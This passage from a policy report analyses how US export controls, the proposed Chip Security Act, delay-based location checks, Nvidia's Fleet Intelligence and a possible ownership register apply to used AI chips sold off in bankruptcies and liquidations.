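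BIS interprets General Prohibition Ten broadly. In May 2025 it warned that companies risked violating the prohibition by using certain Huawei AI chips anywhere in the world, because someone had probably broken US rules in designing or making them. By the same logic, a company that bought smuggled H100s from a liquidator could violate the prohibition just by running them, if it knew they had been smuggled.

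If a trustee finds an email in which the failed company's director admits lying to the manufacturer about who would use the servers, the trustee needs BIS's permission before selling them, even to an American buyer. A lender that has read the email needs the same permission before repossessing them. The prohibition has no exception for people who acquire the servers through a bankruptcy.

On the same day as the Huawei warning, BIS published guidance on how to recognize customers who might divert advanced chips. It recommends that sellers check who owns a customer and when it was founded, and look more closely at companies founded after the controls began in October 2022. If the customer is a data center, sellers should also ask whether it has enough power, cooling and space to run what it is ordering. The guidance creates no new legal duties, but a seller who has received it will find it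 harder to claim later that a warning sign was meaningless.

A seller who notices a warning sign is supposed to resolve it before going ahead. Asking the buyer is often enough. A broker with no data center, for example, might show that it has a contract to supply a university in Ohio. If the broker refuses to answer and the seller closes the deal, the seller would be ignoring the sign. Under the EAR, companies are also not supposed to "self-blind" by discouraging customers from giving them information, so an auctioneer who has a policy of never asking where servers will go is also at risk.

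However, the guidance works best for a seller with some time and some choice of customers. Hao Global, founded in 2014, would have passed the age test, and Earthmade was a real computer dealer. A trustee who checked both against the guidance might have questioned Hao Global because of its empty office and sold to Earthmade without hesitation.

### Six sales compared

The table below applies the rules in force in December 2026 to controlled accelerators. "Chinese parent" means an ultimate parent headquartered in Macau or any D:5 country, and the threshold is 12 million TPP.

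| Sale | Is a license needed? | Who applies? | What depends on knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas auction to a US buyer, for use in the United States | No | Nobody | The seller may not go ahead if it knows that the buyer plans an unlicensed export |
| Texas auction to a Singaporean broker, for delivery in Singapore | Yes | The seller, unless the broker takes responsibility in writing and uses a US agent | The seller may not rely on a license if it knows that the chips will go on to China |
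| Malaysian liquidator to a local buyer | Yes, unless the buyer has a US parent and the liquidator reports the sale | The liquidator | The license requirement applies regardless, but the liquidator may not sell chips it knows to be tainted without BIS's permission |
| German administrator to a German buyer | Only if the buyer has a Chinese parent, or will serve Chinese companies above the threshold | The administrator | The requirement for Chinese customers applies only if the administrator knows about them, but the one for Chinese parents applies regardless |
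| Any seller to a buyer in China | Yes | Whoever ships the chips from the United States or a third country | The license requirement applies regardless, but a deliberate violation can be a crime |
| Sale of shares in the company that owns the servers | Usually not, if the servers and their use stay the same | The company, if it later moves the servers or changes their use | The company needs a license to serve Chinese customers above the threshold, and the buyer may not ignore earlier violations it knows about |

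The trustee in the second sale may not realize that it is the exporter. Auction terms often require the buyer to collect the goods and arrange transport, and a trustee might assume that the buyer also handles the license. Under the EAR, the American seller remains responsible unless the foreign buyer accepts that responsibility in writing and appoints an agent in the United States. A trustee who hands the servers to the broker's freight company without that agreement could owe a penalty for exporting them.

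The broker would also have trouble getting a license if it wanted to hold the servers in stock for later resale. An application has to name the people who will receive and use the goods, and a broker may not have found them yet. Brokers in Singapore can still take part by finding a customer first, but they lose the speed that makes them useful to a liquidator.

The sale of shares is the least certain of the six. A company with a new owner is still the same legal person, so its servers have not obviously been transferred. Suppose an American neocloud sent H100s to its Malaysian subsidiary under the exemption for US companies, then sold the subsidiary to a Singaporean investor. The chips would not have moved, but the reason for the exemption would be gone. BIS could argue that the subsidiary had become a different end user, and it would have a stronger incentive to do so if the new owner were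 Chinese. A careful buyer would ask BIS before closing.

On paper, export law therefore covers used chips abroad fairly thoroughly. Most of the foreign sales in the table require a license, and in the German sale the seller must at least consider the buyer's parent company and customers. For a sale inside the United States, the restrictions depend almost entirely on what the seller knows. A trustee in Texas can sell a thousand H100 servers without a license to a broker it has never met, provided nothing about the broker looks suspicious, while a liquidator in Kuala Lumpur needs a US license to sell ten to a local hospital. The Hao Global, Janford and Earthmade schemes allegedly began with sales inside the United States.

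## Tracking chips after they change hands

After a broker collects a server from a Texas auction, no official routinely checks where it goes. Congress may soon require some form of tracking for exported accelerators, and Nvidia has started to require it of some customers. Tracking would help with liquidations only if it alerted someone when a server disappeared after the sale, and none of the schemes proposed or in use in December 2026 would reliably do so for a server sold inside the United States.

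### The Chip Security Act

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42 to 0 in March 2026 (Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga, *UNANIMOUS*). In July, lawmakers moved to add it and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill, and the Chinese government criticized the move (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

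The Act was not yet law on December 4. A day earlier, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had signaled support for the chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, says that Scott's approval was the last one needed and that congressional leaders had already agreed to include all three bills in the defense bill. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act's chances are good. But the negotiators had not released their final text, which may differ from earlier versions.

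*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered on June 28, is one detailed proposal for tracking chips. It applies to chips and computers in export categories 3A090 and 4A090, among others, if they are designed or marketed for data centers. It covers the A100, H100 and B300, and does not distinguish between new and used chips.

The Commerce Department would have a year to issue a rule. After that, any covered chip exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country would need a "chip security mechanism", a way to verify that it had not gone illegally to an embargoed country. The mechanism could be a periodic audit at the buyer's site, an electronic location check, or a periodic statement from an American company, or another that Commerce trusts, that it can account for all its chips. Commerce could also accept other methods and set different requirements for different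 regions and companies, so the Act might lead to no electronic tracking in some places.

The requirement would apply when a chip moves or changes hands, regardless of when Nvidia made it. A server that a Malaysian neocloud installed in 2024 would need no mechanism while the neocloud kept it. If the neocloud failed and its liquidator sold the server to another Malaysian company, the requirement would apply because the sale would be an in-country transfer. It would apply again at the next resale. In theory, this suits foreign liquidations well, because old chips would come under the rule when they were sold.

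Statements by an American owner would work less well in an insolvency. The owner has to certify that it keeps continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. If an American neocloud reported on its Malaysian servers every six months and went bankrupt a month after its last report, a liquidator could sell the servers before the next report was due. The employees who used to count the servers might have left by then, and if the report never came, someone at Commerce would have to notice.

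Under the June text, Commerce "may" require companies to report chips whose location a mechanism fails to confirm. The version that the House committee passed in March made this mandatory, according to a passage quoted by Rehman (2026) in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. If Commerce did not require reporting, a company that could not locate 40 of its servers might not have to tell anyone. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, also objects that periodic audits give a dishonest owner time to prepare, and wants inspections to be random or at very short notice. The replicas in the Supermicro case are good evidence for that proposal.

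The June text does not direct Commerce to apply any of these requirements to chips inside the United States. A trustee in Texas could sell an American broker servers that have no mechanism, and the broker would need one only when exporting them. A broker who intended to smuggle the servers would not add one. The Act would therefore probably not help with a server that disappeared after an American auction, although it could help if the server disappeared after a sale in Malaysia.

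### Measuring distance by delay

The electronic option relies on the time signals take to travel. A trusted server at a known place, which the bill calls a landmark server, sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long the reply took.

Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 km per second. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 km in both directions together:

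200,000 km/s × 0.010 s = 2,000 km

2,000 km ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

The chip is no more than 1,000 km from the landmark server, assuming the signal went through fiber. If the signal traveled at the speed of light in a vacuum, which no signal can exceed, the limit would be 1,500 km.

Hong Kong is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a signal takes at least 26 milliseconds to make the round trip through fiber. If a chip replied to a landmark server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it could not be in Hong Kong, but it could be in Singapore, Kuala Lumpur or many parts of Sumatra.

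The result is an upper limit on the chip's distance because cables rarely run straight, network equipment delays traffic, and the chip needs time to sign its reply. If signing took 5 of the 10 milliseconds, the chip would be within 500 km, but anyone who didn't know the signing time would have to count all 10 milliseconds as travel. A slow reply is therefore weak evidence of a chip's location. A chip in Hong Kong could take 30 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, but so could one in Kuala Lumpur with a bad connection.

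Using several landmark servers narrows the area, since the chip must be within range of all of them. This will often be enough to identify the country, or at least to rule out China, but not the building. Identifying the country is harder near a border. Hanoi is only about 140 km from China, and a signal can travel that distance and back in 1.4 milliseconds. To confirm that a chip in Hanoi was in Vietnam, Commerce would need a landmark server very close by and a connection with almost no other delay.

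The measurement also depends on a reliable signature. Without one, the landmark server could time a reply but could not verify which chip sent it. Each chip needs its own key, stored in hardware that does not release it, and the manufacturer has to record which key belongs to which chip. The chip's firmware, the built-in software that runs its basic functions, has to answer quickly and resist tampering.

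Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters in 2025 that the technology to track chips was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it. Independent experts agreed. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* says Alphabet reportedly tracks its own AI chips in a similar way. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says working prototypes exist on H100s.

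That is reasonable evidence that the method works, but published trial results that give an error rate are hard to find. If a monthly check of 100,000 legitimately held GPUs failed to confirm even 1 percent of them, investigators would get 1,000 false alarms each time, far too many for BIS's few officers abroad to check in person.

A delay check also can't find a server that is switched off or in a crate, because the server sends no reply. At best, someone notices that an expected reply is missing. For a liquidated server, someone must have set a deadline for the next reply and know whom to ask if none arrives by then.

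### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia built its own location software in 2025. The software estimates roughly where a chip is from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, according to *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025), a Reuters report reprinted in The Star. Nvidia announced it that December as an optional service for keeping data centers running smoothly, and stressed that its GPUs contained no tracking hardware.

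The service, Fleet Intelligence, is now generally available and free. The owner installs a small program, called an agent, on each Linux server. The agent reports temperatures, power use, errors and how busy the GPUs are. It can also have a GPU sign a description of its configuration, using a certificate built into the chip. Nvidia checks the signature and the configuration daily or on request. This check, called attestation, confirms that the chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware.

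Attestation works only on Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation. The monitoring can run on H100s and H200s without attestation, and Nvidia does not list the A100's generation as supported. The software is therefore least useful for the older chips that a failed company is most likely to sell piecemeal. Nvidia said in 2025 that it was examining options for earlier generations.

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, which had been optional, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*. BIS can use the records in its audits, and Nvidia says it will also keep checking customers' sites after shipment. The service then covered more than 100,000 data center GPUs, which may be fewer than Megaspeed alone had imported.

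Three days later, Jensen Huang told senators that the software helps to detect and prevent smuggling. He testified as Nvidia's chief executive, although he had reportedly resigned in November. He added that "no company alone can stop smuggling" (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

Nvidia's description of the service does not cover what happens when an owner sells a server, but part of the answer follows from the design. A liquidator will normally have the drives erased to protect the data of the failed company and its customers, which also removes the agent. The certificate remains in the GPU, so the next owner can reinstall the agent and enroll the same chip.

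Until its new owner enrolls it, an honestly sold server looks the same to Nvidia as a smuggled one. Suppose a Malaysian liquidator wipes and sells 1,000 B300 servers, and 20 of them go to China. All 1,000 stop reporting. If honest buyers enroll 880 of their 980 servers within three months, 120 are still not reporting, and one in six of those is in China. Investigators could check 120 servers, but only if they knew who had bought each one.

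The new owner may also have no duty to enroll. Nvidia's requirement applies to neoclouds, and a broker or university that buys from a liquidator might never have signed a contract with Nvidia. Nvidia could refuse warranty repairs for chips that don't report. That would persuade many honest buyers of recent hardware to enroll, but it wouldn't sway a buyer in Shenzhen, who already gets no repairs from Nvidia.

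If a smuggled GPU sent data to Nvidia, the company could not switch it off, as Tom's Hardware points out, but the data might help investigators work out how it got there. For a Blackwell server sold by a neocloud outside the United States, the software would probably give Nvidia a first sign that something was wrong. It would give no sign for a server full of A100s or for one that an American neocloud had never enrolled.

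### The debate over built-in tracking

Nvidia's main public objection has been about security. When policymakers suggested "kill switches" that could disable exported chips remotely, the company replied that "there is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor" (Export Compliance Daily, 2025) and that the switches would give hackers a way in.

This is a good argument against a kill switch but a weaker one against location checks, which need not be secret or let anyone control the chip. Huizenga's June text does not direct Commerce to require kill switches, hardware changes or geofencing, which disables a chip outside a permitted area. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* found similar limits in an earlier draft. Nvidia's software also supports the distinction, since the company calls it read-only and is publishing the agent's code so that outsiders can look for flaws.

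The objection is stronger against a stricter bill that Foster plans for 2027, which would require a license to operate an advanced GPU, with a check before the chip could connect. This could make a smuggled server useless, which no location check can do. But a software fault or a stolen key could then shut down lawful data centers.

Whether tracking is ready is also disputed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately said words to the effect of "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarizes the interview. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine and had put nothing in writing,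 so this is only Foster's account, but the company's decision a few weeks later to require its own software makes it more believable.

Trade associations also want proof that location verification works at a global scale before the law takes effect. The CAIS Action Fund calls this a catch-22, because nobody can test the technology at that scale without deploying it. A trial in a few dozen data centers would still give a useful error rate long before a worldwide rollout. ASF and GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026) argues that existing location technology is sufficient, though GeoComply sells such technology.

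A trial is less likely to settle whether customers will trust the chips. After American lawmakers began calling for location checks, China's cybersecurity regulator summoned Nvidia to ask whether its chips had backdoors. Nvidia denies that they do. Other foreign customers might reasonably worry about what the US government could learn from the location data, or what it might demand later. If they bought from another country's manufacturers instead, the United States would lose the sale and the chance to track the chips. The June text lets Commerce waive the requirements if they put an undue burden on American competitiveness.

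How much privacy a customer loses depends on what the software collects. Fleet Intelligence records how busy each GPU is, and a rival could learn something about a company's business from that. A location check needs only the chip's identity, the time and the delay. Under Huizenga's text, Commerce would have to clarify how the rules apply in countries whose laws restrict sending data abroad.

Tracking might even increase trust in used chips. A location record going back to the first sale would reassure buyers worried about tainted chips, so creditors might want one too.

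### A register of chip owners

A delay check gives a chip's rough location but not its owner. Huizenga's text would let Commerce keep a record of each covered chip's location and current end user, and require the companies that design, sell, distribute or guard exported chips to supply the information. Rehman argues that the record should be compulsory because it would help enforcement now and could help verify an international treaty later.

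The text does not set out which events the record should include. A register that followed a server through a bankruptcy would need reports like these:

| Event | What to record | Who could report it |
|---|---|---|
| First sale | Serial numbers of the server and each GPU, the owner and the site | The manufacturer or its dealer |
| Default | The lender's claim, and who holds the server after a repossession | The lender |
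| Auction or private resale | The new owner and the destination | The seller, with confirmation from the buyer |
| Repair | The numbers of any GPUs removed or added, and where the removed ones went | The repair company |
| Scrapping | The numbers of the destroyed parts, with proof of destruction | The recycler |

Repairs might look like a minor detail, but a register that listed only whole servers would quickly go out of date. At the 9 percent annual failure rate that McNulty gives, and assuming that GPUs fail independently, the chance that a server with eight GPUs loses at least one in a year is:

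1 − 0.91⁸ ≈ 0.53

About half of all servers would then need a new GPU each year, and the old GPUs would go to workshops that might repair and resell them.

Nobody seems to have published an official estimate of what a register would cost, and the June text calls only for Commerce to analyze the costs of chip security mechanisms. The reporting itself should be cheap compared with the hardware. If 250,000 servers each need one report a year, and each report takes an employee half an hour at $100 an hour, reporting would cost $12.5 million a year, or $50 per server. That is less than 0.02 percent of the $280,000 that Earthmade allegedly paid for each one. Checking the reports would cost extra, but the register would be of little use without it.

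The US aircraft register shows how ownership records can go out of date. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) records who owns each American civil aircraft, along with sales and lenders' claims. Owners have to report when they sell, scrap or export an aircraft, but for a long time they did not have to renew their registration regularly, and many changes went unreported. In 2010 the FAA estimated that about a third of its roughly 357,000 aircraft records might be inaccurate. It then made registrations expire unless the owner renewed them, at first every three years and now every seven.

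Aircraft are also much easier to register than GPUs. An aircraft can't lawfully fly without registration, and officials at airports can read the number painted on its outside. A GPU server works just as well unregistered, in a locked room that no inspector visits. Seven years between renewals would be far too long for chips, since a server could be sold, smuggled and worn out in that time. Chip registrations would probably need to be renewed every year, and more often just after a sale.

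Lenders report to aircraft registers largely because it protects them. If two lenders claim the same jet, the one that registered first usually has priority. American lenders already file public notices of their claims on a borrower's equipment, but these often describe it in general terms, such as "all equipment". If the law gave priority only to lenders who listed their GPUs by serial number, lenders would have a reason to keep their entries in a chip register accurate. A bankruptcy trustee could then start with a list of the GPUs the company should have.

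A register with yearly renewals would be better than the other schemes for detecting servers that disappear after a liquidation. When the trustee reported the sale, the broker would have to confirm receipt of each server by serial number. If the broker later failed to renew a server's registration or report its resale, the Commerce Department would know which server was missing and who had it last. This would avoid much of the confusion caused when a liquidator sells servers in mixed lots.

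The broker could also falsely renew the registration of a server already in Shenzhen. Requiring a signed reply from the chip at each renewal would make this harder, because the broker would need a working, connected GPU close enough to a landmark server. A register and a delay check therefore work much better together. For A100s, which Nvidia's software does not support, Commerce would still have to rely on paperwork and inspections.

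Huizenga's text allows for both a record and a delay check, but requires neither. It also lets Commerce demand the information only for chips that are going abroad or are already there. Tracking a server sold at a Texas auction would require Congress to extend the reporting duty to sales between American companies. Otherwise, the server would enter the register only if the broker admitted to an export. With the extension, many more honest owners would have to file reports, including universities and hospitals that will never export anything.
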